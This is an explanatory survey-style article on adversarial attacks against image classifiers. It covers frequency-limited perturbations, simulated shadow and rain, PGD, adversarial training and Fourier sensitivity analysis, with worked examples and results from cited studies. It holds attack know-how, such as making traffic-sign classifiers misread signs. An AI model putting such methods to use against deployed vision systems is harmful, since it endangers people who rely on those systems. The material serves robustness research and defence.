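# Frequency, shadow and rain attacks on image classifiers

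## What the attacks are and the terms needed to judge them

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. In 2013 researchers found that small deliberate changes to a picture can make such a network give the wrong label. The best-known change is faint noise spread over the pixels, but an attacker can also alter chosen spatial frequencies, darken part of the picture as a shadow would, or draw rain across it.

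A frequency, shadow or rain attack can make a classifier label a photograph of an American speed-limit sign "speed limit 35" when a person still reads 25. A frequency perturbation adds a faint pattern made only of waves of chosen widths. Wide waves produce soft blotches and narrow ones produce fine grain, but a person usually notices neither without seeing the pattern on its own. A shadow attack darkens a triangle across the face of the sign by multiplying the lightness of every pixel inside it by the same factor. A person sees the triangle but probably takes it for an ordinary shadow. A rain attack draws thin bright streaks over the frame, like the trails that falling drops leave while a camera's shutter is open, and a person takes them for bad weather.

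*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. Work on shadows and rain needs a narrower definition, in which someone alters an input on purpose so that the model errs while a person would still give the original label. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) states this formally as three conditions: the classifier's label changes, the human annotator's label does not, and the original and altered images lie within a set distance of each other in the annotator's own feature space. Nobody can compute that distance directly, so researchers use substitutes, and the choice of substitute matters a good deal for shadow and rain attacks.

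### Frequencies and the discrete cosine transform

A row of pixels is a list of brightness values. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which the JPEG image format also uses, rewrites the list as a sum of cosine patterns, from slow variation (low frequency) to fast variation (high frequency). Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, give the formula for a square image. For one row of four pixels it reduces to

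$$V_j = N_j \sum_{i=0}^{3} x_i \cos\left[\frac{\pi}{4}\left(i+\frac{1}{2}\right)j\right], \qquad N_0=\frac{1}{2},\quad N_1=N_2=N_3=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of a pixel and $V_j$ is the amount of pattern $j$ in the row, called its coefficient. Take the row 10, 10, 20, 20, a darker half followed by a brighter half. The pattern for $j=0$ is flat, and its coefficient is half the sum of the pixels, 30. The pattern for $j=1$ falls once from left to right. Its coefficient is 0.707 × (10 × 0.924 + 10 × 0.383 − 20 × 0.383 − 20 × 0.924), or −9.24, which is negative because the row rises where the pattern falls. The coefficient is 0 for $j=2$ and 3.83 for $j=3$, the fastest pattern, which sharpens the edge in the middle.

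| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pixels | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |
| DCT coefficients | 30 | −9.24 | 0 | 3.83 | 1,000 |
| Coefficients with the last removed | 30 | −9.24 | 0 | 0 | 985.4 |
| Pixels rebuilt from these | 8.96 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 21.04 | 985.4 |

The squares add up to the same total in both forms because the constants $N_j$ make the transform orthonormal, which means it preserves length. Removing the last coefficient blurs the row. The jump between the second and third pixels shrinks from 10 to 5, and the two flat halves begin to slope.

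A real image has a two-dimensional grid of coefficients for each colour channel, with the coefficients for the most slowly varying patterns at the top left. To make a low-frequency perturbation, an attacker chooses values for a block in that corner of a new grid, sets the rest to zero, transforms the grid into pixels and adds the result to the image.

### Budgets, access and the standard attack

Most attacks on classifiers work under an Lp budget, a cap on the size of the pixel change. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) sets out the three usual measures. L0 is the number of altered pixels, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. The blurring in the table altered the four pixels by −1.04, 2.5, −2.5 and 1.04, so its L0 size is 4, its L∞ size is 2.5, and its L2 size is 3.83, which equals the deleted coefficient. An L2 cap therefore sets the same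 limit whether the change is measured in pixels or in frequencies, but an L∞ cap does not.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method for finding a damaging change inside a budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))\right)$$

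The loss $L$ measures how wrong a model with parameters $\theta$ is about an image whose true label is $y$. Its gradient gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attack moves each pixel a small distance $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ returns any pixel that has left the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 can move only between 92 and 108. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture covers only changes within the budget.

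PGD needs the model's gradients, which makes it a white-box attack. Black-box attackers don't have the target's gradients. Some can query the target and read its confidence in each label, others see only the winning label, and others never query it at all. Those who never query the target make adversarial examples against a substitute model and rely on transfer, which means that an image altered to fool one model also fools another. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) used confidence scores to attack traffic-sign classifiers with simulated shadows. In *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception*, Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) used one model's gradients to place simulated rain, then tested the same images on other models. Both papers report black-box results, but only the shadow attacker could keep adjusting a shadow until the target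 failed.

### What the success rates count

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of the field by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), defines it as the number of successful adversarial examples divided by the total number of adversarial examples. This definition doesn't specify how to count images that the model misclassified before the attack. Guo, Frank and Weinberger avoid the problem by starting only from images that the model labels correctly. Zhong and colleagues divide by every image in the test set, which makes little difference because their two classifiers correctly labeled 99.63% and 99.00% of unaltered signs.

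Zhai and colleagues report that ordinary simulated rain, with no adversarial tuning, had a success rate of 45.5% against Inception v3, a widely used classifier. They also report that the model's accuracy on rainy images was 54.5%. The two figures add up to 100%, so the success rate includes images that the model already misclassified without rain, which made up 4.1% of the set. Unless the rain corrected some of these errors, it caused 41.4 of the 45.5 percentage points.

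Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If both measures count every image, it equals 100% minus the attack's success rate. Both numbers depend on the attack as well as the model, so a stronger attack can lower robust accuracy even if the model is unchanged.

### Two kinds of adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images with their correct labels. In the PGD version, which Mądry and colleagues introduced, training solves one problem nested inside another:

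$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For each training image, PGD searches for the change $\delta$ that most increases the current model's loss. The training step then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed image, and the two steps repeat. In the 2017 paper "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", the best network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks tested and 64% against transferred ones. These are early results for the method and don't describe present-day models.

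The repeated search takes a lot of computation, so early attempts to use adversarial training on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, relied on a single gradient step instead. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that an Inception v3 model trained this way misclassified only 26.6% of images under the one-step attack, but 64.8% when they added a small random step before the gradient step. Training had distorted the model's loss near each image, so the gradient there was a poor guide for the attack. Researchers call this fault gradient masking. It made the model harder to attack with the one-step method without making it much more robust.

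Their remedy was ensemble adversarial training, which generates the attacked training images partly from the model in training and partly from other models that are already trained and held fixed. Training the new model does not change the fixed models' gradients, so it cannot weaken the attacks made from them. Under the worst of 20 transferred attacks, each limited to changing pixel values by 16 of 256 brightness levels, the error of Inception v3 fell from 51.2% with ordinary training to 34.0% with ensemble adversarial training. Against white-box attacks that take several steps, the ensemble-trained models did about as badly as the model trained on one-step attacks.

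Ensemble training thus protects mainly against transferred noise, while PGD training is aimed at an attacker who has the model's gradients. PGD training is not always the stronger defence, since Tramèr and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which ensemble-trained models often withstood a generative black-box attack better than models trained on multi-step attacks. But "robust" means different things for the two methods, and papers often blur the difference. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) describes the methods separately, while *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method* (2023) lists ensemble training among the state-of-the-art defences without distinguishing the two. Zhai and colleagues call their three defended targets "adversarially trained", but all three are ensemble-trained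 models from Tramèr and colleagues, so a successful attack on them is no evidence about a PGD-trained model.

### Why a budget describes shadow and rain badly

Zhong and colleagues measured real shadows in 400 photographs and found that lightness inside the shadow averaged 0.43 times the lightness outside it. At that factor, a light grey pixel with the value 200 drops to about 80. This change of about 120 levels is far more than the 16 that Tramèr and colleagues allowed. Raising the L∞ cap to 120 would allow the shadow, but it would also allow an almost uniform grey rectangle with no sign in it. L0 is no better a measure, because it counts the pixels covered but not how much they change. A triangle of shade and a triangle of black paint over the digits have the same L0 size, though the sign is still readable under the shade and not under the paint.

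The problem with Lp norms predates these attacks. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, noted that attacks and defences typically use Lp norms to measure perceptual similarity, although two images can look alike without being close in Lp distance. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gave cases of the reverse, in which a handwritten digit is closer in both L0 and L2 to a digit of another class than to a noisy copy of itself. Mądry and colleagues themselves left better notions of perceptual similarity to future work. The problem also affects defences, since models hardened against L∞ changes still fail on small rotations and translations, as *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out.

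Researchers who simulate shadow and rain limit the form of the change instead. A shadow attack may draw one simple polygon with one darkness. A rain attack limits the number of drops and the direction and brightness of the streaks, and Zhai and colleagues make the rain visible on purpose. These limits keep the picture plausible, but they have no common unit, so the size of a shadow with a darkness value of 0.43 can't be compared with that of a given density of rain. A higher success rate for one attack therefore doesn't show that it is stronger at equal size.

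Gilmer and colleagues offer better terms for the comparison. A perturbation is indistinguishable if a person can't detect it when comparing the picture with the original. A content-preserving perturbation may be obvious as long as the subject stays the same, and a non-suspicious input only has to pass for a real one. Faint frequency perturbations are meant to be indistinguishable, which is the strictest of these standards. Shadow and rain attacks are meant to preserve the content and look ordinary. This is arguably more realistic, since a driver passing a sign has no clean photograph to compare it with. Whether people find the results ordinary has to be tested in experiments with people, because a norm can't measure it.

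### The file, the scene and the lens

"Shadow" and "rain" can each refer to changes made in three places. One is the image file, where the attacker alters pixel values after the camera has taken the picture. This gives the attacker exact control but requires access to the image between the camera and the classifier. All simulated shadows and computer-drawn rain streaks are changes to the file, however natural they look.

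A change to the scene happens in front of the camera, as when an object casts a shadow on a real sign or water falls between the sign and the camera. Passers-by can see it. Distance, viewing angle and exposure affect how the change appears in the image the classifier receives. For example, a falling drop appears as a streak because it moves during the exposure. A change to the lens, such as drops on the lens or on the glass in front of it, affects only that camera, wherever it is pointed. Someone standing beside the sign would notice nothing wrong, but someone watching the camera's picture might.

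Published categories do not always match these distinctions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues sort physical attacks by their form, listing the shadow attack as "light based" and two raindrop attacks, AdvRain and AdvRD, as "sticker", along with stickers meant for vehicles. When judging a risk, where the change is made matters more than the material used, because the location determines what an attacker needs access to and who might notice.

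Each kind of evidence supports only certain claims. Spectral measurements can show which frequencies a classifier depends on, but not whether an attacker can exploit them. Digital experiments can establish that a damaging change exists within stated limits and how often a given search finds it. Physical tests can show that an effect persists when a real camera captures the image, but only in the conditions tried, which are usually few. Only human ratings can support the claim that a picture looks natural or keeps its label. Benchmarks allow a fair comparison of models, but only for the attacks they include.

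## Measuring which image frequencies classifiers depend on

Training a classifier on noisy images makes it better at classifying them but often worse at classifying foggy ones. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tried to explain this by the frequencies that noise and fog change. Their main tool was the Fourier heat map, which shows how often a classifier errs on images with a single wave pattern added.

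### The Fourier heat map

The map is based on the discrete Fourier transform, which is closely related to the DCT and represents an image as a sum of waves running in any direction. Each cell of the map stands for one wave, with the widest waves at the centre and the narrowest at the edge. A cell's direction from the centre is the direction in which its wave runs.

To fill in cell $(i,j)$, Yin and colleagues take the wave $U_{i,j}$, scaled to an L2 length of 1, and add it to every test image at a fixed size $v$:

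$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

The factor $r$ is randomly +1 or −1, drawn separately for each colour channel. Each cell shows the share of altered images that the classifier gets wrong for one wave. Since $v$ is the same for every wave, a difference between two cells can't come from the size of the change.

On CIFAR-10 they set $v$ to 4, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and averaged over 1,000 images. A colour channel has 32 × 32 pixels, so a wave with an L2 norm of 4 changes a typical pixel by 4/32, or 0.125. That is about 32 of 255 brightness levels, four times the L∞ budget of 8 common on this dataset, and a person would easily see the pattern.

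The ordinary CIFAR-10 model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues also tested a model trained with added Gaussian noise and one trained adversarially with PGD. Both made far fewer errors at high frequencies, but more at the very lowest. A test with random noise of a fixed size, filtered to a chosen frequency range, gave similar results. The ordinary model had less than half the error rate of the other two when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, but did much worse when it contained only high ones. On ImageNet, training with noise also reduced errors at high frequencies and increased them at the lowest.

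A single wave can serve as a crude attack that needs no gradients or search. Some waves of size 15.7 cut an ImageNet model's accuracy below 30%, and some of size 24 cut it below 10%, though a person could still recognise the subject.

### Why noise training helps with noise and hurts with fog

Natural images have most of their energy in low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly, so it is strongest relative to the image at high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Many kinds of blur also alter mainly fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast change the slow variation from one region to the next. Yin and colleagues proposed that noise training and adversarial training teach a model to ignore fine detail, which makes noise and blur less harmful but makes the model depend more on the slow variation that fog disturbs.

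They checked this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 images with common kinds of damage at five severities. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the severities.

| Training | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Glass blur | Motion blur | Fog | Contrast | All 15 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68 | 54 | 57 | 81 | 90 | 82 | 77 |
| Gaussian noise | 92 | 83 | 80 | 77 | 72 | 57 | 83 |
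| Adversarial | 83 | 69 | 80 | 80 | 73 | 77 | 81 |
| AutoAugment | 78 | 86 | 76 | 85 | 95 | 95 | 86 |

The gains on noise are large and consistent. The gains on blur are less consistent, and accuracy on motion blur fell slightly. Adversarial training raised overall accuracy from 77% to 81%, but it also raised the error rate on fog from 10% to 27%. A common summary score divides a model's error on each kind of damage by the ordinary model's error, then averages the results. By that score, the adversarially trained model is 8% worse than the ordinary one.

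Yin and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by putting a filter in front of a model so that it received only low frequencies. This model also improved on noise and blur and got worse on fog and contrast, which is good evidence that losing high frequencies causes the pattern.

One of Yin and colleagues' own experiments shows a limit of this explanation. They trained a model on random noise with the same average strength as simulated fog at every frequency. The model became more robust to low-frequency waves on the heat map. But it did worse on the simulated fog itself, with no attacker optimising it, and accuracy at the heaviest setting fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The average strength at each frequency doesn't capture how the waves line up to form a haze. Yin and colleagues also suspected that a model can learn to ignore high frequencies but would lose too much information by ignoring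 low ones, which hold most of an image's content.

The trade-off isn't inevitable either. Training with AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of image transformations, raised accuracy on 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, including fog and contrast, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast operations. But the heat map showed that the resulting model was still less robust than the ordinary model at some frequencies.

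These results are for networks from 2019, but researchers still use the method. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) compares pruned networks by their heat maps on CIFAR-10 and leaves a systematic analysis of larger images to future work.

### Relative change and the case for high frequencies

Early defences against adversarial examples, such as JPEG compression, assumed that the perturbations were high-frequency noise that one could filter out. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, offered measurements in support of the assumption. They attacked a VGG-19 network on 200 CIFAR-10 images with four methods, including PGD and a black-box attack, and compared the DCT coefficients before and after. Their measure, the relative change in DCT, is for each frequency $f$

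$$\mathrm{RCT}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{V'_n(f)-V_n(f)}{V_n(f)}\right|$$

where $V_n(f)$ is the coefficient in the original image $n$ and $V'_n(f)$ the coefficient in the attacked one. For all four attacks the change was mostly in middle and high frequencies and very small in low ones.

Dividing by the original coefficient inflates the score where that coefficient is small. In the earlier four-pixel row, the DCT coefficients are 30, −9.24, 0 and 3.83. A perturbation that adds exactly 1 to each of them favours no frequency, but the relative change is 3% for the first coefficient, 11% for the second and 26% for the fourth. For the third it is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Natural images have small coefficients at high frequencies almost everywhere, so even a flat perturbation scores high there.

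Averaging makes this worse. If one image in 200 has a coefficient of 0.01, a change of 1 in that coefficient adds 0.5 to the average for the whole set.

Yin and colleagues had measured the perturbations without this division. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, PGD perturbations had roughly equal energy at all frequencies. They are "high-frequency" only compared with natural images, and such a flat spectrum would produce much the same map that Wang and colleagues found. For an adversarially trained model, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency, like the images themselves.

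Relative change is a reasonable measure of how far an attack overwrites what the image contained at a given frequency, but it can't show how the attacker distributed the perturbation across frequencies. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) still uses the same kind of ratio for amplitudes, because images have much less amplitude at high frequencies than at low ones.

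Wang and colleagues also proved that the total pixel change is at least as large as the change in the lowest Fourier coefficient, and concluded that an attacker who wants to go unnoticed should avoid changing low frequencies. But the same bound holds for every other coefficient, so the proof gives no reason to prefer high frequencies. Each coefficient is a sum of pixel values multiplied by factors of size 1, so none can change by more than the pixels do in total.

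Their third piece of evidence avoids both problems. They removed one frequency at a time from CIFAR-10 images and recorded how much the model's score for a class changed. In ordinary models, the middle and high frequencies contributed noticeably to the score, while in adversarially trained models nearly all of the contribution came from low frequencies. It remained unclear whether this was true of classifiers in general or only on CIFAR-10.

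### PGD inside chosen frequency bands

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) repeated the removal test on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On both datasets, scores depended mainly on low frequencies even before adversarial training.

They also built an attack, DCT-PGD, that searches for a damaging change within a chosen set of frequencies. At each step it takes the gradient of the loss, transforms it with the DCT, sets all coefficients outside the chosen set to zero, transforms the result back into pixels and takes a normal PGD step:

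$$\delta_f = \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(D^{-1}\left(D(\nabla_x L)\odot M\right)\right)$$

$D$ is the DCT, and the mask $M$ is 1 for permitted frequencies and 0 for the rest. Maiya and colleagues numbered the frequencies from 0 to 63 and attacked each separately, then repeated the attack on 16 equal bands with a stronger, automatically tuned method. Most of their models were ResNet-18s. The L∞ budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the two larger datasets.

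On CIFAR-10, ordinary models were most vulnerable to attacks on high frequencies, and adversarially trained models to attacks on low frequencies. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, ordinary models were most sensitive in the low to middle range, and adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum without changing the overall trend. The datasets still differed when Maiya and colleagues switched to VGG-16 networks and when they shrank the larger images, so neither architecture nor image size seems to explain the difference.

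A separate experiment measured the difference by training 36 models per dataset. Each model was trained on images with some share of the frequencies in one of four bands randomly deleted, then tested on normal images. Deleting 90% of the lowest band (frequencies 0 to 15) reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, about 10 on TinyImageNet and about 35 on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest band made little or no difference except on CIFAR-10, the dataset that supplied much of the early evidence for high-frequency perturbations.

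Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that DCT-PGD has a weakness under an L∞ budget. The sign step keeps only the direction of each pixel's change, which puts back some of the frequencies that the mask removed, so a "low-frequency" attack contains some high frequencies. For example, if the mask permits only the slow pattern 0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92 in a row of four pixels, the sign step turns it into 1, 1, −1, −1. The result has a sharp edge in the middle, and 15% of its energy is in the fastest pattern. The L2 version has no sign step, and it gave similar results when Maiya and colleagues measured which frequencies of the perturbation affected the model's output.

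Maiya and colleagues then used the band-limited perturbations for adversarial training. Models trained against one frequency resisted attacks at that frequency, even when that frequency was low. This is compatible with the findings of Yin and colleagues, although Maiya and colleagues present it as a correction. Yin and colleagues found that training on fog-like noise made a model more robust to low-frequency waves but did not help with fog. On ImageNet, giving more weight to low frequencies in training raised robust accuracy and lowered accuracy on clean images. But when low frequencies had 90% of the weight, robust accuracy fell steeply, probably because the training then neglected the middle range.

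Later work also found that the dataset matters. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that PGD perturbations against an ordinary vision transformer had less high-frequency content on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The attack method matters too. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that searches the compressed code of an image-generating network instead of the pixels. Its perturbations are almost entirely low-frequency, while those of the pixel-based attacks it was compared with cover a wider range of frequencies. Yin and colleagues had warned in 2019 that the statistics of adversarial perturbations would depend on how the attacker makes them.

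### How much each band of ImageNet can do

In *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness* (IJCAI 2024), Zhang, Luo and colleagues measured how useful each frequency band is for classification and how vulnerable it is to attack. They divided the Fourier spectrum of ImageNet pictures into rings of equal width. For each ring, they tested an ordinary model on images containing only that ring's frequencies and trained a MobileNetV1 network from scratch on such images. They also attacked both models with PGD limited to that ring. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

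| Frequencies | Ordinary model, filtered images | Retrained model, filtered images | Ordinary model, attack in the ring | Retrained model, attack in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 11.4 | 58.6 | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| 15–30 | 0.4 | 59.3 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| 45–60 | 0.2 | 59.5 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| 75–90 | 0.2 | 57.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 105–120 | 0.1 | 52.8 | 6.8 | 0.0 |

The ordinary model classified about 73% of full images correctly. Every ring up to 120 held enough information for a retrained network to exceed 50% accuracy, including rings in which a person can't make out the subject. An attack in any of these rings made the ordinary model misclassify most images, though it still got 17.5% right when the attack was in the lowest ring.

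The 17.5% does not prove that low frequencies are intrinsically safer, because the attacker had far fewer values to adjust in the lowest "ring". This is a small disc at the centre of the spectrum, with about 700 Fourier coefficients per colour channel, while the ring from 75 to 90 has about 7,800. The attack also used a sign step, so some of its effect may have come from frequencies outside the chosen ring.

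The retrained models are evidence against defending a network by training it only on low frequencies, which would help if high frequencies were the weak point. The network trained on frequencies 0 to 15 fell to 0.3% accuracy under an attack in that range, well below the ordinary model's 17.5%.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Most of the networks discussed so far are convolutional, meaning they build up their answer from small overlapping neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two kinds of network are vulnerable at the same frequencies. They made adversarial images against each model, filtered out the frequencies above a cutoff, and measured accuracy as they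 raised the cutoff and let more of the perturbation back in.

For four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40% as the images became sharper, then fell to zero as the higher frequencies of the perturbation returned. At the lowest cutoffs, the models did about equally well on attacked and natural images, so the low-frequency part of the perturbation did almost no harm. For three vision transformers, accuracy was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower on attacked images than on natural ones at low cutoffs, and it began to fall at a lower cutoff than for the convolutional networks. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and with four attacks. Adversarially trained convolutional networks also showed a gap at low cutoffs, which fits the 2019 finding that attacks on such models use lower frequencies.

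This test can't show whether attacks on transformers put more energy into low frequencies or transformers are more sensitive to the same amount of low-frequency energy. The result also doesn't hold for every recent model. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) finds that adversarial examples for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, depend on middle and high frequencies, and that attacks limited to low frequencies are inefficient.

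Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering out middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks. The evidence for this is weak. Their attacks targeted the unfiltered model, so the attacker didn't know about the filter, yet accuracy still peaked at about 40%. An attacker who knows about the filter can search among the frequencies it lets through, and accuracy may then fall much further, as it did to 0.3% for Zhang and colleagues' low-frequency network.

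### Why a sensitivity map does not predict an attack

A heat map predicts much of the effect of damage that nobody has optimised, such as noise, and this seems to hold for newer models. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, with noise of equal overall size, the accuracy of two InternVL3 models fell most when the noise was at the frequencies where the models were most sensitive to visual patterns.

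An optimised attack is different because it combines many frequencies and fits the combination to one image. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model gives the right answer by some margin, and a small change in frequency $f$ reduces the margin by $g_f$ per unit of size. A single wave of size $v$ reduces it by $v\,|g_f|$. An attacker with the same L2 budget can spread the change over all frequencies in proportion to their effect, and reduces the margin by

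$$v\sqrt{\sum_f g_f^2}$$

If the 1,024 frequencies in one channel of a CIFAR-10 image all have the same effect, a perturbation that combines them has 32 times the effect of a single wave of the same size. A model could therefore look robust in every cell of its heat map and still fail against a combined perturbation a small fraction of the size of those tested. For the same reason, a wide band of frequencies with weak effects can be more dangerous than a narrow band with strong ones. If each coefficient matters equally, the 7,800 coefficients in Zhang and colleagues' ring from 75 to 90 give an attacker about 3.3 times the effect of the 700 in the central disc.

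Measuring dependence by removing frequencies can mislead in the same way, because a model can classify well without a signal and still respond strongly to a misleading one. When Zhang and colleagues deleted everything above frequency 105, the ordinary model's accuracy fell only from about 73.2% to 72.8%, which suggests that it hardly uses those frequencies. Yet an attack confined to them cut its accuracy to 4.5%.

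*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) found little difference between frequency bands in Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. With an L∞ budget of 8 levels and 400 test items, PGD succeeded 79.0% of the time when limited to low frequencies, 82.25% when limited to high ones and 81.25% without a limit. The band limit was applied after the sign step, which reduces the leakage that affected the earlier studies. But the budget is large, and a smaller one might reveal a difference between bands.

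Changing the frequencies a model uses does not reliably make it robust either. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the first layers of several convolutional networks with a fixed DCT. On ten ImageNet classes, a modified ResNet-18 kept 31.4% accuracy under pixel-based PGD, against 14.4% for the normal version. When the attacker changed the DCT coefficients directly, accuracy fell to 5.6% and 0.0%. However, this attack could change a pixel by up to 0.122, about twelve times the limit of the pixel-based attack, and it left visible patterns. The low figures therefore don't cancel the gain under pixel-based PGD, but they show that the gain depends on the attack.

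*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of cause and effect. The study used networks trained so that their internal responses resembled brain scans of people looking at pictures, which makes the networks somewhat more robust. Across these networks and several controls, robustness rose with the share of PGD perturbation energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image, a middle band that matters for human recognition. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.87 for the lowest frequencies and −0.81 for 56 to 112 cycles.

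Shao and colleagues then tried to produce the same robustness by imposing only the frequency preference. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of all waves outside a chosen frequency band, which pushed the networks to rely on that band. Networks pushed toward the middle band became less robust than the baseline, especially when 50% of the images were scrambled. Pushing networks toward low frequencies improved robustness modestly at best, although it shifted their frequency use much further than the brain-based training had. Pushing them toward both bands together also reduced robustness. Shao and colleagues conclude that, despite the correlation of 0.98, the frequency profile is probably a by-product of whatever makes the brain-guided networks robust.

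## Experiments with perturbations limited to low or high frequencies

An attacker who perturbs an ImageNet photograph pixel by pixel has to choose about 150,000 values. Limiting the perturbation to low frequencies leaves far fewer values to choose, and from 2018 onwards researchers found that some attacks then need fewer queries or fool more defended models. This is surprising because an unrestricted attacker could already use every low-frequency perturbation. The restriction can help only when the search is imperfect, as it is when the attacker has few queries or few steps, or has to work on a different model from the target.

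### Searching inside a mask

Most of these attacks filter the perturbation with a mask $M$ of ones and zeros, much as DCT-PGD filters the gradient, then use the model's response to improve the perturbation and repeat. The filtered perturbation is

$$\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta)=D^{-1}\left(D(\delta)\odot M\right)$$

Suppose a perturbation raises the third pixel in a row of four by 4 and leaves the others unchanged. Its DCT coefficients are 2, −1.08, −2 and 2.61. A mask that keeps only the first two coefficients changes the perturbation to 0.29, 0.71, 1.29 and 1.71. An attacker limited to low frequencies therefore has to change neighbouring pixels by similar amounts.

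Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, used 299 × 299 pixel images. In most of their comparisons between models, the mask kept a block of 128 × 128 coefficients, which is 16,384 of the 89,401 in each colour channel, or 18.3%. Their smallest mask, 32 × 32, kept 1.1%.

### Fewer queries in black-box attacks

In 2018, Guo, Frank and Weinberger first tested random noise, without searching for effective perturbations. They added noise of a fixed L2 norm to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often a ResNet-50's prediction changed. It changed least often when the noise was spread over all frequencies, and most often when the noise was confined to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, which is 1/64 of the coefficients.

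They then gave the attacker the model's gradients and used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.

| Coefficients kept | Values to choose | Mean squared change | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 0.000028 | 100.0 |
| 1/64 | 2,352 | 0.000069 | 100.0 |
| 1/256 | 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5 |
| 1/1,024 | 147 | 0.000156 | 56.0 |

When restricted to 1/64 of the coefficients, the attack still always succeeded, but the mean squared change was 2.5 times as large, so the L2 size was about 1.6 times as large. The restriction therefore made the optimised attack somewhat weaker, although it had helped random noise.

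A rough calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose again that each coefficient reduces the model's margin by a fixed amount per unit of change. If an optimised attack must be 1.6 times as large when confined to the block, the block accounts for about 40% of the total squared effect. Random noise spreads its energy evenly over all the coefficients, including those with little effect. Confining the same energy to the block, which has 1/64 of the coefficients but 40% of the squared effect, multiplies the noise's typical effect by $\sqrt{0.4 \times 64}$, or about 5. Black-box attackers who query a model rely on random trials, so they stand to gain from this restriction.

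Guo, Frank and Weinberger adapted two such attacks to sample their random perturbations from low frequencies. The boundary attack uses only the model's top label. It starts from an image altered so heavily that the model misclassifies it, then takes random steps back towards the original, keeping those that leave the image misclassified. The NES attack (for "natural evolution strategies") uses a score from the model to measure the loss at random points around the image, then estimates a gradient from these measurements and follows it.

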